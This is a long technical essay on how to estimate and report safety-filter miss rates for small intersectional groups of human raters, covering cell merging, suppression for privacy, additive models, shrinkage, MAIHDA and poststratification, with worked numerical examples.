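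Some of these omissions were probably unnecessary. In 2019, the sample of Black eighth-graders taking the mathematics test was too small to report in 11 states, where the median sample was 43 students. Yavuz and Grekov (2026), in *An Appraisal of Small Area Estimation Methods*, drew samples of that size from four larger states and applied statistical models, including shrinkage. The resulting estimates were more accurate than ordinary averages from 62 students in about 94% of comparisons. The agency would have published those averages but withheld results from the smaller samples.

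Researchers who study raters also leave out small groups. In *LLM-as-a-Demographic*, Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini (2026) used 971 annotators to test whether language models can imitate the judgements of demographic groups. They removed categories with too few people, leaving two genders and three races (Asian, Black and White), and crossed no more than two attributes because narrower groups had too few annotators. Even so, the remaining groups averaged only 1.6 ratings per text. They found that giving a model a demographic profile moved it away from the judgements of minority groups, but the study doesn't show whether the smaller groups they removed would have fared better or worse.

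If an evaluator crossed gender with ethnicity in DICES-350 and withheld every cell with fewer than ten raters, the results would omit five of the ten cells and 38 of the 104 raters. They would leave out all the multiracial raters, as well as the White men and Asian women, whose agreement scores were among the most unusual in the dataset.

Withholding cells can also make the worst-group score look better than it is, because removing a cell can lower the highest miss rate but never raise it. A filter could then meet a limit on that rate only because the cell where it exceeds the limit is too small to report. The report should state how many cells and raters were withheld, and describe the result as the worst *reported* cell. Withheld raters should still count in the overall score, as NAEP's unreported students do.

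### When a small cell identifies a rater

Privacy is a separate reason to withhold a score, and it can require a different minimum group size. Data Quality Campaign (2017) describes the minimum size in American school accountability as the smallest number of students a subgroup can have without revealing information about any one of them. Making a score more precise does not protect privacy, because a very precise score for one person reveals more about them than a vague one.

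Homan and colleagues' published estimate for nonbinary raters describes a single person. Anyone who knew this contractor took part could learn how strictly they rated. Oddly, a merge protected the four Middle Eastern and North African raters, but this person had no such protection. The ratings are also public, and leaving a score out of the report doesn't protect raters if a data release lists their attributes beside their verdicts.

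If a cell has only two members, each can work out the other's score. For example, if the cell's miss rate is 0.20 and one member knows that hers is 0.06, the other's must be 0.34. A larger cell does not protect its members when they all agree, because the group's result is then also each member's result.

A reader may also be able to calculate a score that the evaluator withheld. Suppose a report on DICES-350 gives the score for all 57 women and for every ethnic group of women except the four multiracial ones. The reader can multiply each score by its number of raters, subtract the ethnic groups' totals from the total for all women, and divide by four to get the missing average. If the published scores have three decimal places, the result is off by no more than 0.014. Rounding to two decimal places gives some protection, because the result could then be off by as much as 0.14.

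To prevent such calculations, rules from the New Mexico Department of Health require analysts to also withhold any percentage or rate that would reveal a hidden value. If the report gives totals for each gender and each ethnicity, hiding the cell for multiracial women means also hiding the cells for multiracial men and for both the women and the men of at least one other ethnic group. Protecting four people therefore removes at least four of the ten cells. Leaving out the total for multiracial raters, or merging some groups, may lose less information.

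Rules designed for medical records can be too strict for ratings. The Arkansas Department of Health's *Small Numbers Standards* (2025) call for withholding most counts from one to nine and any rates calculated from them. In the conversation about the lynching tree, nine of the 25 White raters said "unsafe", so the comparison with Black raters could not be published under that rule. A verdict on a chatbot's reply is usually much less sensitive than a diagnosis. But raters are often contractors whose employer knows who took part, and their verdicts on racism or politics can reveal opinions they would rather keep from a manager. The evaluator should find out who could recognise the raters before setting a minimum count.

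### Reporting single attributes only: HUMAINE

The third choice is to collect several attributes but report each separately. The largest recent example is HUMAINE, a comparison of chatbots by Prolific, which recruits people for online studies. In *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026) describe how 23,404 people in the United States and Britain compared 28 language models. Each participant picked a topic and sent the same messages to two anonymous models for at least three turns. They then chose a winner or declared a tie, overall and on four dimensions such as trust, ethics and safety.

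The study recruited people in 22 single-attribute groups: three age bands and four ethnic categories in each country, plus three political groups in the United States and five in Britain. Crossing all three attributes would give 36 American cells (3 × 4 × 3) and 60 British ones (3 × 4 × 5), or 96 in total, with an average of 244 people each. Because a participant compares only two of the 28 models at a time, each model would appear in only about 17 comparisons per cell. Each single-attribute group supplied at least 1,848 comparisons, or about 130 per model.

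Petrova and colleagues analysed the comparisons with a model that gives every chatbot a general skill, *θ*, and adjusts it for the participant's age, ethnicity and politics. The advantage of chatbot A over chatbot B for a given participant is

*η* = (*θ*<sub>A</sub> − *θ*<sub>B</sub>) + (*d*<sub>A</sub> − *d*<sub>B</sub>) / √3,

where *d* is the sum of a chatbot's three adjustments:

*d* = age adjustment + ethnicity adjustment + politics adjustment.

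The chances of A winning, a tie and B winning are in the ratio e<sup>*η*</sup> : *ν* : e<sup>−*η*</sup>, where a larger *ν* means more ties. The model also pulls the adjustments toward zero unless the data show clear differences. It then averages them, weighted by each group's share in the census, so that the overall ranking represents the two countries' populations instead of the participants.

Chatbots' ranks varied most by age. A chatbot's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Mistral's Magistral Medium ranked first among Americans aged 18 to 34 but fifth among those aged 55 or over. Among Britons, it ranked second in the younger group and tenth in the older one. Ranks exaggerate differences between chatbots with nearly equal scores, and many of the lower-ranked chatbots were statistically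 indistinguishable. But this probably doesn't explain why ranks varied most by age, because the same problem affects the ranks for ethnicity and politics.

The result contrasts with DICES-350's advice that age may matter less than gender and ethnicity when recruiting raters. The two studies asked different questions, since HUMAINE's overall ranking measures which chatbot people prefer. HUMAINE provides much less evidence about how age affects safety judgements, because 65% of its comparisons on trust, ethics and safety were ties.

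### Why an additive model cannot find a crossed effect

HUMAINE's equations rule out crossed effects before anyone looks at the data. Take one chatbot and four groups of participants with the same politics, and write *a* for the age adjustments and *e* for the ethnicity adjustments. The crossed effect depends on the difference between younger Black and younger White participants, minus the same difference among older ones:

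(*a*<sub>young</sub> + *e*<sub>Black</sub>) − (*a*<sub>young</sub> + *e*<sub>White</sub>) − (*a*<sub>old</sub> + *e*<sub>Black</sub>) + (*a*<sub>old</sub> + *e*<sub>White</sub>) = 0.

Every term appears once with a plus and once with a minus, so the answer is zero whatever values the model learns. More participants would make the adjustments more precise, but the answer would still be zero.

Suppose younger Black and older White participants prefer chatbot A with *η* = 0.5, and younger White and older Black participants prefer chatbot B by the same amount. Ignoring ties, A wins 73% of comparisons in the first two groups and 27% in the other two. If the four groups are equal in size, these preferences cancel, and the model would predict that A wins 50% of the time in every group.

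The missing effect can even bias the overall score. If younger Black and older White people each made up 40% of the population and the other two groups 10% each, but the study recruited equal numbers of all four, chatbot A would win 64% of comparisons in the population and 50% in the study. Separate census weights for age and ethnicity would not correct the difference, because half the people in both the population and the sample would be young, and half would be Black. A correction would require weights for each combination of age and ethnicity, and a model with a term for those combinations.

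Petrova and colleagues released their data, so other researchers could add such a term. Crossing only age and ethnicity would give 12 cells per country, with about 70 comparisons per chatbot in an average cell. This might be enough to detect large crossed effects, at least with some shrinkage.

An evaluator who plans to report only single attributes can run a similar check. For each cell, the evaluator subtracts the additive prediction from the raw score and divides by the cell's standard error, then sums the squares of the results across cells. If the total is much larger than chance would produce, the additive model does not fit. In the table of thirty equal cells, if the crossed effects have a standard deviation of 0.03, this test would detect them about 98% of the time with 24 raters per cell but only about 30% with four. Passing the test is therefore reassuring only if the cells are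 reasonably large.

### Bounding a crossed disparity from single attributes

If only single-attribute scores are available, they still limit what a cell's score can be. Miss rates cannot be negative, so a cell that makes up a share *s* of a group with miss rate *g* has a true miss rate of at most *g*/*s*. If women have a miss rate of 0.18 and half of them are Black, the rate for Black women cannot be above 0.36. The limit soon becomes useless for smaller cells. For a cell that is a fifteenth of the women, it would be 2.7, which rules nothing out because no miss rate can exceed 1.

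To do better, the evaluator needs an assumption. Molina and Loiseau (2022), in *Bounding and Approximating Intersectional Fairness through Marginal Fairness*, suppose that the attributes are statistically independent of one another, both among all the people in the data and among those with the same outcome. For ratings, the second part would mean that the "unsafe" verdicts from women come from Black raters as often as the "unsafe" verdicts from men do, and likewise for the "safe" verdicts. A cell's rate is then the overall rate multiplied by the relative rate for each of its attributes. For Black women in the running example this gives

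0.16 × (0.18 / 0.16) × (0.20 / 0.16) = 0.225,

which is very close to the additive prediction of 0.22. Disparities multiply in the same way. Suppose there are only two ethnic groups, Black and White, and all four cells are equal in size. Women's miss rate is 1.29 times men's and Black raters' is 1.67 times White raters', so the highest cell should be 2.14 times the lowest. (Molina and Loiseau take logarithms, which turns the product into a sum.)

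In that example, however, the true miss rate is 0.27 for Black women and therefore 0.09 for White women, a ratio of 3.0. The calculation leaves out much of this disparity because it assumes there is no crossed effect.

Molina and Loiseau write that their conditions almost never hold exactly. For yes-or-no verdicts, the conditions can hold only if at most one of the attributes is related to the verdict. If women and Black raters both say "unsafe" more often, both are over-represented among the "unsafe" verdicts and under-represented among the "safe" ones. Gender and ethnicity are then related across all verdicts, even if they are unrelated within each set. An evaluator can make the attributes independent in the whole pool by recruiting equal numbers for every cell, but cannot also make them independent within each verdict.

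Their more general result allows for some dependence. It adds a margin to the logarithm of the single-attribute ratio:

2√2 × *s*\* / √*δ*.

Here *s*\* measures how far the data depart from the two independence conditions, and *δ* is the share of comparisons between people's groups that may exceed the bound. An evaluator can estimate *s*\* fairly well even when some cells are small, because the error depends on the size of the whole sample. But the margin grows quickly, and with *δ* = 0.1, the value in their experiments, an *s*\* of only 0.1 multiplies the bound by 2.4 and raises the ratio from 2.14 to 5.2.

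The bound also leaves out the cells an evaluator is most worried about. It allows a tenth of the comparisons to exceed it, and in a table of thirty equal cells, any one cell is involved in only about 7% of the comparisons. All of one cell's comparisons could therefore be far above the bound without contradicting it.

In tests on data from 2.5 million people in the 1990 US census, the simple product of single-attribute ratios came reasonably close to the true disparity on average, but Molina and Loiseau call their bounds "not very effective". On artificial data the product failed because the differences between cells cancelled out when each attribute was measured separately. They suggest crossing attributes where there are enough people and multiplying the ratios for the rest. Their algorithm starts with separate attributes and repeatedly joins the two whose combination brings the data closest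 to independence, as long as every resulting group has enough people. In DICES-350, an evaluator could cross gender with ethnicity and leave age separate.

### When each choice is defensible

| Choice | What it assumes | What it costs | When it is defensible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merging cells chosen in advance | The cells' true scores differ by less than the standard error of their difference | A failing cell may disappear into a larger neighbour | Earlier data or knowledge of the subject suggests that the cells judge alike |
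| Merging cells after seeing the scores | Chance did not influence the choice | Invented differences, or hidden ones | Only to explore the data, with the raw cell scores alongside |
| A catch-all category | The members have something relevant in common | A score that nobody can interpret or follow up | To protect privacy or keep people in the overall score, but not to describe a group |
| Withholding imprecise scores | Readers will not take a missing score for a good one | Minorities disappear first, and the worst-group score can look better than it is | The interval is too wide to guide any decision, and the report counts the missing cells and raters |
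| Withholding scores for privacy | Readers cannot recover the score from totals or released data | Other cells may have to go too | Someone could recognise the raters, and their verdicts are sensitive |
| Single attributes only | Crossed effects are too small to matter | Failures that cancel or are diluted stay hidden | A check with reasonably large cells found little departure from addition, or the report makes no claim about cells |

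## Shrinking a cell's score toward what other raters predict

Shrinkage moves each cell's score toward a value predicted from other raters, which avoids merging cells or withholding scores. The score moves a long way if the cell has four raters and barely moves if it has a hundred. An evaluator needs a prediction for each cell and an estimate of how far true scores tend to be from the predictions.

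### How far to move a raw score

Call the cell's raw score *Z* and the prediction *p*. The shrunken estimate is

*p* + *w*(*Z* − *p*),

where the weight *w* is between 0 and 1. With a weight of 1 the cell keeps its raw score, and with a weight of 0 it gets the prediction.

Both *Z* and *p* can be wrong. In a cell of *n* raters, the raw score's sampling variance is *s*² = *σ*²/*n*, where *σ* is the standard deviation between raters in the same cell. The prediction is wrong to the extent that the cell really differs from it, and *τ*² is the variance of cells' true scores around their predictions. If the two errors are unrelated, the estimate's average squared error is

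*w*²*s*² + (1 − *w*)²*τ*².

This is smallest when *ws*² = (1 − *w*)*τ*², so the best weight is

*w* = *τ*² / (*τ*² + *s*²).

In the running example, *σ* is 0.10. Suppose the prediction for every cell is the overall average of 0.16, and true scores have a standard deviation of 0.04 around it. A raw score of 0.30 then leads to these estimates:

| Raters in the cell | Weight | Estimate | Typical error of the raw score | Typical error of the estimate |
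|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.39 | 0.215 | 0.050 | 0.031 |
| 25 | 0.80 | 0.272 | 0.020 | 0.018 |
| 100 | 0.94 | 0.292 | 0.010 | 0.010 |

The same weight can be written as *n* / (*n* + *σ*²/*τ*²), which here is *n* / (*n* + 6.25). The prediction therefore counts for as much as about six raters from the cell.

Counting ratings instead of raters would distort the weight too. If an evaluator treated 400 ratings from four raters as independent, the weight would be 0.83 and the estimate would be 0.276 instead of 0.215. Herlihy and colleagues faced this problem when they tested speech-recognition systems on 4,282 recordings from 105 speakers. When they averaged each speaker's recordings first, the groups became smaller and their method moved the extreme scores further toward the mean. When they treated every recording as independent, they found support for an interaction between race and gender,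 but the speaker averages gave no clear evidence of one.

### Estimating how much cells differ

Nobody knows *τ* in advance, but the raw scores contain information about it. They vary because true scores differ and because of sampling error, so an evaluator can subtract the part due to sampling. With cells of equal size,

*τ*² ≈ variance of the raw scores − *σ*²/*n*.

Herlihy and colleagues derive a version for unequal cells. For *K* cells with *n<sub>a</sub>* raters each and *N* raters in total, it is

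*τ*² ≈ [∑ *n<sub>a</sub>*(*Z<sub>a</sub>* − *m*)² − (*K* − 1)*σ*²] / (*N* − ∑ *n<sub>a</sub>*²/*N*),

where *m* is the average raw score weighted by cell size. They estimate *σ* from all the cells together. On hospital data, 95% intervals for raw scores based on this shared value contained the true score about as often as they should, while intervals based on each cell's own variance were too narrow.

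The estimate of *τ* can be poor when cells are small. Suppose there are thirty cells of four raters each. The raw scores should have a variance of about 0.0041, of which 0.0025 is sampling error, leaving 0.0016 as the estimate of *τ*². With only thirty scores, that estimate has a standard error of about 0.0011. An error of that size in either direction would change the weight for a cell of four from 0.39 to 0.17 or 0.52. In about 5% of such studies, the subtraction would give zero or less, so the formula would set *τ* to zero and give every cell the same score. A Bayesian model is less abrupt because it averages over the plausible values of *τ*.

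### From James and Stein to small areas

The idea goes back to a result Charles Stein published in 1956. When someone estimates three or more averages at once, another method has a lower expected total squared error than the raw averages, whatever the true values are. In 1961 Willard James and Stein gave a formula that achieves this by moving every average toward a fixed point. The guarantee covers the total error, not the error of each average.

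The James–Stein formula works better for cells of equal size than for rater cells, which vary in size. Herlihy and colleagues used a variant that allows for unequal sizes but still multiplies every cell's distance from the mean by the same factor. With ten cells of 4 raters, ten of 25 and ten of 100, and the variances above, that factor would be about 0.88. A raw score of 0.30 from four raters would fall only to 0.283, because the large cells dominate the calculation of the factor.

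Bradley Efron and Carl Morris later explained the method in Bayesian terms. The spread of true scores across cells acts as a prior for each cell. The approach is called empirical Bayes because the evaluator estimates that prior from the same data. It produces the weight derived above, which does depend on cell size. Statistical agencies use closely related methods, called small-area estimation, for places and groups with few respondents in a national survey, such as the Black eighth-graders in states with small samples.

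### Overall mean or additive prediction

The simplest prediction is the overall mean. *MESD* (Popoola and Sheppard, 2026) uses it in a measure of whether a model's explanations are equally stable for all intersectional groups. Each group's estimate moves toward the average for everyone with the same true outcome. The weight is *n* / (*n* + *λ*), the same form as above, where *λ* controls how much the estimate shrinks.

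Shrinking toward the overall average is a problem for minority cells. They tend to be small, so their estimates move furthest, toward an average that comes mostly from other people. Suppose two cells have a true miss rate of 0.22, one with four raters and the other with 100. Shrinking toward an average of 0.16 gives them estimates of 0.183 and 0.216 on average, so the smaller cell looks much closer to the average only because fewer of its members took part. If the additive prediction from the cells' attributes is also 0.22, shrinking toward that prediction instead gives both cells 0.22 on average.

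The bias can extend to a whole group. Suppose a study has 24 Black raters, four in each of six cells defined by gender and age band, and their true miss rate is 0.20. Shrinking the six cells toward 0.16 and then averaging them gives about 0.176. The 24 raters alone would give an estimate with a standard error of 0.02, so shrinking has made a reasonably good score worse.

An overall mean can be far from representative. *Sociodemographic inequalities in student achievement* (Prior, Evans and colleagues, 2022) divided 90,744 eleven-year-olds in London schools into 144 cells by term of birth, gender, eligibility for free school meals, special educational needs and ethnicity. The cells' scores formed two clusters, mostly because pupils with special educational needs scored far lower, and the overall mean fell between them. It was also 0.40 standard deviations below the average pupil's score, because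 it gave disproportionate weight to small cells, which tended to have low scores.

Evans, Leckie and colleagues (2024), in *A tutorial for conducting intersectional multilevel analysis of individual heterogeneity*, recommend the additive prediction because it should usually be closer to a cell's true score, though they note that simulations have yet to test this rigorously. The advantage may be small on average because the additive prediction requires more estimates: eight instead of one with two genders, three age bands and five ethnicities. Suppose additive effects account for three quarters of the variance between cells, leaving crossed effects with a standard deviation of 0.02. With four raters in each of the thirty cells, the typical error is about 0.030 when shrinking toward the additive prediction and 0.032 when shrinking toward the overall mean. With 25 raters per cell, the errors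 are 0.016 and 0.018. The better reason to use the additive prediction is that the errors no longer fall mainly on groups whose ratings differ from the average.

An evaluator can also shrink the shifts, as Petrova and colleagues do in their comparison of chatbots. This helps when an attribute has many values and some groups are small, but it partly brings back the original problem because a small ethnic group's shift moves toward zero. Two genders also provide almost no information about how much shifts vary, which is needed to set the weight.

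### MAIHDA step by step

Health researchers have a standard procedure for shrinking cell estimates toward an additive prediction, called multilevel analysis of individual heterogeneity and discriminatory accuracy (MAIHDA). "Multilevel" means that the model treats people as members of cells, as an education study treats pupils as members of schools. Evans and colleagues demonstrate it on simulated health data for 33,000 people in 384 cells.

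The usual alternative is a regression with a separate coefficient for every interaction. Van Dusen, Cian and colleagues (2024), in *Comparing the efficacy of fixed effect and MAIHDA models in predicting outcomes*, point out that the number of these coefficients grows exponentially as attributes are added. Researchers often drop those that aren't statistically significant, which assumes that those crossed effects are zero. If they include all the interactions, the regression reproduces the raw cell scores. MAIHDA keeps every cell but describes all the crossed effects with a single variance. Evans and colleagues need 13 coefficients and that variance, while a full regression would need 384 coefficients.

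The evaluator first assigns each rater to a cell and counts the raters in each. Readers should know that if the smallest cells all belong to one minority, shrinkage will affect that minority's scores most.

The first model contains only the cells. For rater *j* in cell *a*, it is

*miss rate of rater j* = *β*<sub>0</sub> + *u<sub>a</sub>* + *e<sub>j</sub>*,

where *β*<sub>0</sub> is an overall mean, *u<sub>a</sub>* is the cell's distance from it and *e<sub>j</sub>* is the rater's distance from the cell. The model estimates a variance for each of the last two terms. In the running example these are 0.0016 and 0.01, so the share of variance between cells is

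0.0016 / (0.0016 + 0.01) = 13.8%.

This share is also the correlation between two raters from the same cell, and the weight that a cell's raw score would get if the cell had only one rater.

The second model adds a shift for each attribute value but no interactions. The term *u<sub>a</sub>* now measures how far a cell is from its additive prediction, so its estimate is a shrunken crossed effect. If its variance falls from 0.0016 to 0.0004, addition accounts for 1 − 0.0004/0.0016 = 75% of the variance between cells. The other 25% comes from crossed effects, which have a standard deviation of √0.0004 = 0.02. The next table compares the running example with the simulated and real data:

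| | Running example | Simulated health data | London pupils aged 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of variance between cells, first model | 13.8% | 9.4% | about 30% |
| Share of variance between cells, second model | 3.8% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Between-cell variance explained by addition | 75% | 91% | about 97% |

### What the remaining variance says about crossed effects

A figure like 97% does not rule out sizeable crossed effects in particular cells. In Prior and colleagues' data, 24% of the cells had a crossed effect that was statistically significant and larger than 0.1 standard deviations, a difference that education researchers often consider meaningful. Many of these effects involved ethnicity and free school meals. White pupils eligible for free meals tended to score lower than the sum of the separate effects predicted, and eligible Black pupils tended to score higher.

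Eligible Black pupils still scored low in that second result. Both attributes were associated with low scores, and these pupils' scores were less low than adding the two associations would predict. Evans and colleagues also warn against reading a crossed effect as an advantage or disadvantage. *Understanding unequal ageing* describes an exchange in which Lizotte and colleagues disputed the usual interpretation of what MAIHDA reveals about intersectional disadvantage, and Evans and colleagues replied that the concerns were unfounded. An evaluator who wants to know which cells fare worst should look at their total scores, including the additive part.

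In a small table, part of the percentage explained by addition arises by chance. Thirty cells have 29 independent differences among them, and the seven shifts for gender, age and ethnicity can always fit some of these. Addition would seem to explain about 7/29, or 24%, of the variance even if cells' scores were unrelated to their attributes. Restricted maximum likelihood, a common option in statistical software, corrects for this, but ordinary maximum likelihood does not. The correction hardly matters for the tutorial's 384 cells, where the part due to chance is about 3%.

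With few raters per cell, the model may also fail to detect crossed effects that exist. In thirty cells of four raters, if crossed effects had a standard deviation of 0.02, restricted maximum likelihood would estimate the remaining variance as zero about 35% of the time, and ordinary maximum likelihood would do so about 74% of the time. With 25 raters per cell, these figures fall to about 3% and 14%. An estimate of zero from small cells is therefore weak evidence that adding the separate group effects is enough.

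Adding attributes one at a time shows how much of the variance between cells each one explains. In *Understanding intersectional inequality in access to primary care providers*, age explained 48% and immigration status 18%, while income, race and gender explained only 5% or 6% each. These figures leave out the part of an attribute's effect that depends on other attributes. In the invented table where opposite differences cancelled, gender would explain none of the variance, although it made a large difference within each ethnic group.

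Evaluators cannot assume that crossing more attributes will raise the share of variance between cells. In *Methodological insights into multilevel analysis of individual heterogeneity and discriminatory accuracy*, Humbert (2024) tried increasingly complex combinations of attributes on a survey of more than 42,000 people about gender-based violence and found no significant relationship between that share and the number of cells.

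### A model for individual ratings

MAIHDA normally uses one outcome per person. Ratings fit this if everyone judged the same items, because each rater then has a single comparable miss rate, but they don't fit if the table is sparse and raters judged different items. For yes-or-no outcomes, Evans and colleagues suggest adding up the answers in each cell to save computing time. This is harmless when each person gives one answer, but with several ratings per person it would again use the number of verdicts as the sample size instead of the number of raters.

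A model for individual ratings needs separate terms for raters and items. Using *Y<sub>ij</sub>* for rater *j*'s verdict on item *i*, it can be written as

log-odds(*Y<sub>ij</sub>* = unsafe) = *α* + *shifts for rater j's attributes* + *c<sub>a</sub>* + *r<sub>j</sub>* + *t<sub>i</sub>*.

Here *c<sub>a</sub>* is the crossed effect of the rater's cell, *r<sub>j</sub>* is the rater's own strictness and *t<sub>i</sub>* is the item's severity. Each of these three comes from a bell curve centred on zero, and the model estimates the three standard deviations. In brms, the R software that Homan and colleagues used, the formula is

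`unsafe ~ gender + age + ethnicity + (1 | cell) + (1 | rater) + (1 | item)`.

The rater term stops one strict rater from making her whole cell look strict. If a cell has only two raters and both are strict, the model attributes most of that strictness to the individuals, because raters differ widely in every cell. The item term accounts for raters in some cells having seen worse items. For ordered verdicts, the evaluator can replace the log-odds with a two-threshold scale like the one Homan and colleagues used.

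This model treats a cell as equally strict about every item. But Black and White raters disagreed about the lynching tree conversation far more than they usually do, which suggests that a cell's strictness can vary by item. Adding `(1 | item:cell)` allows for that variation. Without this term, the model may understate the uncertainty about how the cell would judge new items.

Models of ratings often leave out the cell term. *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs* (2025) uses an ordinal mixed model with effects for country, gender, age, politics and ethnicity, but no interactions. Gender was the only attribute with a significant coefficient for toxicity ratings. A cell term would have shown whether some combinations of attributes differed even though most single attributes did not.

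A multilevel model may also fail to share information between small groups. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026), which is about deciding when an evaluation of a language model has enough data, pools results across the items in a grouping, such as one model on one task. This makes a score less sensitive to a few odd items. But the paper analyses each grouping separately, so a grouping with little data gains nothing from the others' data.

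The evaluator also needs to convert the model's output from log-odds back to miss rates, and should do this by averaging predicted probabilities over raters and replies rather than reporting the prediction for a typical rater and reply. Suppose a typical rater has log-odds of −2.5 for a typical reply, which is a probability of 0.08. If raters and replies together vary with a standard deviation of 1.5 in log-odds, the average probability is about 0.14, because severe raters and bad replies raise it more than lenient raters and mild replies lower it.

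### Fitting and checking the model

Bayesian software usually fits such a model by drawing thousands of plausible sets of values in several separate runs, called chains. Homan and colleagues used four chains of 2,000 draws and discarded the first half of each. They required R-hat, a statistic that compares the chains, to be below 1.01 and the effective sample size to be above 1,000. Their largest models could take days to fit on a single processor, and they warn that such models quite often fail to converge.

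Small cells make fitting harder because the plausible range for a cell's effect depends on a standard deviation that the model is still estimating. A common solution, called a noncentered parameterization, is to write each effect as that standard deviation times a standard normal value. *Bayesian Uncertainty Quantification of Breast-Cancer Pathology AI Agreement* (2026) uses this form and also counts divergent transitions, which are warnings that the software could not properly explore some region of possible parameter values. One of its 100 simulated datasets still failed the checks after a second attempt, so the summary covers the other 99 and a note reports the failure.

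With few cells, the prior for the standard deviation of crossed effects also matters. Petrova and colleagues give the spread of their demographic adjustments an exponential prior with a mean of 1/12, which puts 95% of the probability below 0.25, favouring small differences between groups. An evaluator should refit the model with a wider and a narrower prior and report how much the cell estimates move. In the running example, the crossed effects' standard deviation of 0.02 is about 0.15 in log-odds, so a prior concentrated around 2 or 3 would be a poor choice.

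Passing the software's checks only means that the software fitted the chosen model properly. To see whether the model describes the data, the evaluator can simulate new ratings from it and compare them with the real ones. The simulated raters should vary about as much as the real raters, and the raw scores of the simulated cells should be about as spread out as those of the real cells. If real cells disagree about particular items much more than simulated cells do, the model probably needs the item-by-cell term.

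### Why Homan and colleagues' model barely shrank some crossings

Homan and colleagues' model pools raters and conversations, but it gives each demographic interaction an ordinary coefficient. The interactions do not share a variance, so the model cannot use the data on one to estimate how large the others are likely to be. Only a fixed prior shrinks them. The paper describes this prior as a Student's *t* distribution with three degrees of freedom and a scale of 2.5, which is very wide compared with the standard deviation of about 0.8 among raters with the same attributes.

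Under that prior, the estimate for East Asian women would keep about 98% of its value from the data alone. The prior actually used may have been narrower, because the intervals for combinations with no raters run from about −3.2 to 3.2. That range matches a scale of 1, whereas a scale of 2.5 would give about −8 to 8. With a scale of 1, the estimate for East Asian women would keep nearly 90% of its value, and the estimate for Indigenous raters with less education would keep about 60%.

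Giving the interactions a shared variance could have changed the estimates a lot. If the model had estimated their standard deviation at 0.3, for instance, the East Asian estimate would have shrunk to about 40% of its published value and the Indigenous one to little more than a tenth. Both effects may still exist, but their published sizes depend heavily on treating each interaction as unrelated to the rest.

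### Poststratification: from cells back to groups

An evaluator who has estimates for all the cells can combine them into a score for a larger group. Poststratification weights each cell by its share of the population, not by its share of the raters:

*group score* = ∑ *N<sub>a</sub>* × *estimate<sub>a</sub>* / ∑ *N<sub>a</sub>*,

where *N<sub>a</sub>* is the number of people in the population who belong to cell *a*. Suppose the estimates for Black women are 0.28, 0.24 and 0.18 from the youngest age band to the oldest. If the study recruited equal numbers in each band, a simple average gives 0.233. If the bands make up 20%, 30% and 50% of the population, the weighted score is 0.218.

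Political scientists combine this step with a multilevel model to estimate opinion in each American state from national polls. *Locally Equivalent Weights for Multilevel Regression and Poststratification* (2026) reanalyses a classic example, in which Kastellec, Lax and Phillips combined five national polls from 2004 on same-sex marriage and weighted the results with census data. Another analysis in the paper divides people by gender, four age bands and three levels of education, giving 24 cells in each state. Many cells would contain few respondents or none, so their raw averages would be useless.

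For a safety filter, the evaluator has to choose which population the weights should represent. Census counts suit a claim about a country, but a company may care more about its chatbot's users, who may be younger. The weights should come from counts for each full combination of attributes, because separate totals for each attribute cannot correct for effects that depend on the combination.

Poststratification needs an estimate for every cell in the population, including those without raters. The model gives a cell without raters its additive prediction, with an interval that allows for an unknown crossed effect and errors in the shifts. The evaluator can use this prediction in a group score but should not publish it as a finding about the cell. To get an interval for the group, the evaluator calculates the weighted score for each of the model's draws and takes the middle 95%. A cell with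 few raters and a large population share can make that interval much wider, so it is often the best place to recruit more raters.

Weights can only correct for attributes that the evaluator recorded and crossed. DIVE recruited nobody without a technical or community-college education, so neither weighting its raters nor adding education to the model could supply the views of people with less schooling.

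## How accurate shrinkage is and when it hides a failing cell

In studies where researchers know the true scores, shrunken estimates for small cells are usually much more accurate on average than raw scores. But shrinkage makes the estimate worse for a cell whose true score is far from its prediction, and an evaluator looking for failures may care most about that cell.

### A test on hospital patients

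Herlihy and colleagues used records of diabetes patients from 130 American hospitals. They trained a model on a quarter of the records to predict which patients would return to hospital within 30 days, and treated its performance on the other 73,988 admissions as its true performance. They assumed the hospital would give extra care to the 20% of patients with the highest predicted risk. They then drew samples of 5,000 from the 73,988 admissions and used them to estimate how the model performed in 32 cells of race, age band and gender. One sample had 2,689 women, 620 of them aged 80 or over, but only six Hispanic women of that age. Eight of the sample's cells had fewer than ten patients, and nearly half had fewer than 25.

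Their own method is a form of regression called the lasso. A cell's estimate is a constant plus a coefficient for each of its attributes, a coefficient for the cell itself, and terms for clinical features such as earlier hospital visits. The lasso picks the coefficients that minimise

∑ (*estimate<sub>a</sub>* − *Z<sub>a</sub>*)² / *σ<sub>a</sub>*² + *λ* × *sum of the coefficients' absolute values*,

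where *σ<sub>a</sub>*² is the sampling variance of the raw score *Z<sub>a</sub>*. If *λ* is zero, the cells' own coefficients let the estimates match the raw scores exactly. If *λ* is very large, every cell gets the same score. Herlihy and colleagues chose *λ* by cross-validation, which means fitting the model on nine tenths of the patients, checking it on the rest, and repeating this for each tenth.

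They compared the lasso with raw scores, a James–Stein formula, empirical Bayes and an earlier method called model-based metrics. Across 20 samples and six performance measures, the lasso, James–Stein and empirical Bayes were all substantially more accurate than raw scores, especially in cells of 25 patients or fewer. The lasso tended to do best in small cells and empirical Bayes slightly better in large ones, but the differences among the three were much smaller than their improvement over raw scores.

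The lasso's 95% intervals contained the true score about 95% of the time and were up to 20% narrower than the intervals for raw scores. Narrowing the raw-score intervals by 20% would take about 1.6 times as many patients. But the lasso's coverage rate is an average over all 32 cells, so the intervals for one unusual cell could contain its true score much less often.

### When the model leaves out the interaction

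Model-based metrics, a method developed for medical AI (Miller, Gatys and colleagues, 2021, *Model-based metrics*), did worse in this comparison. The method fits a statistical model to the risk scores an AI system gives people in each group, simulates new scores from that model, and computes the group's performance from the simulated scores. Its intervals were the narrowest, but too often they did not contain the true value. The comparison was somewhat unfair, because Herlihy and colleagues gave their lasso a coefficient for every cell but gave model-based metrics only the separate attributes.

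Miller and colleagues simulated five million people and estimated the performance of an imaginary heart-risk model from samples of up to 10,000. When the risk scores contained interactions, such as one between race and age, an evaluation model without interactions was much less accurate than the raw estimates, even in some of the larger groups. Evaluation models that included interactions did well, with the biggest gains in small groups.

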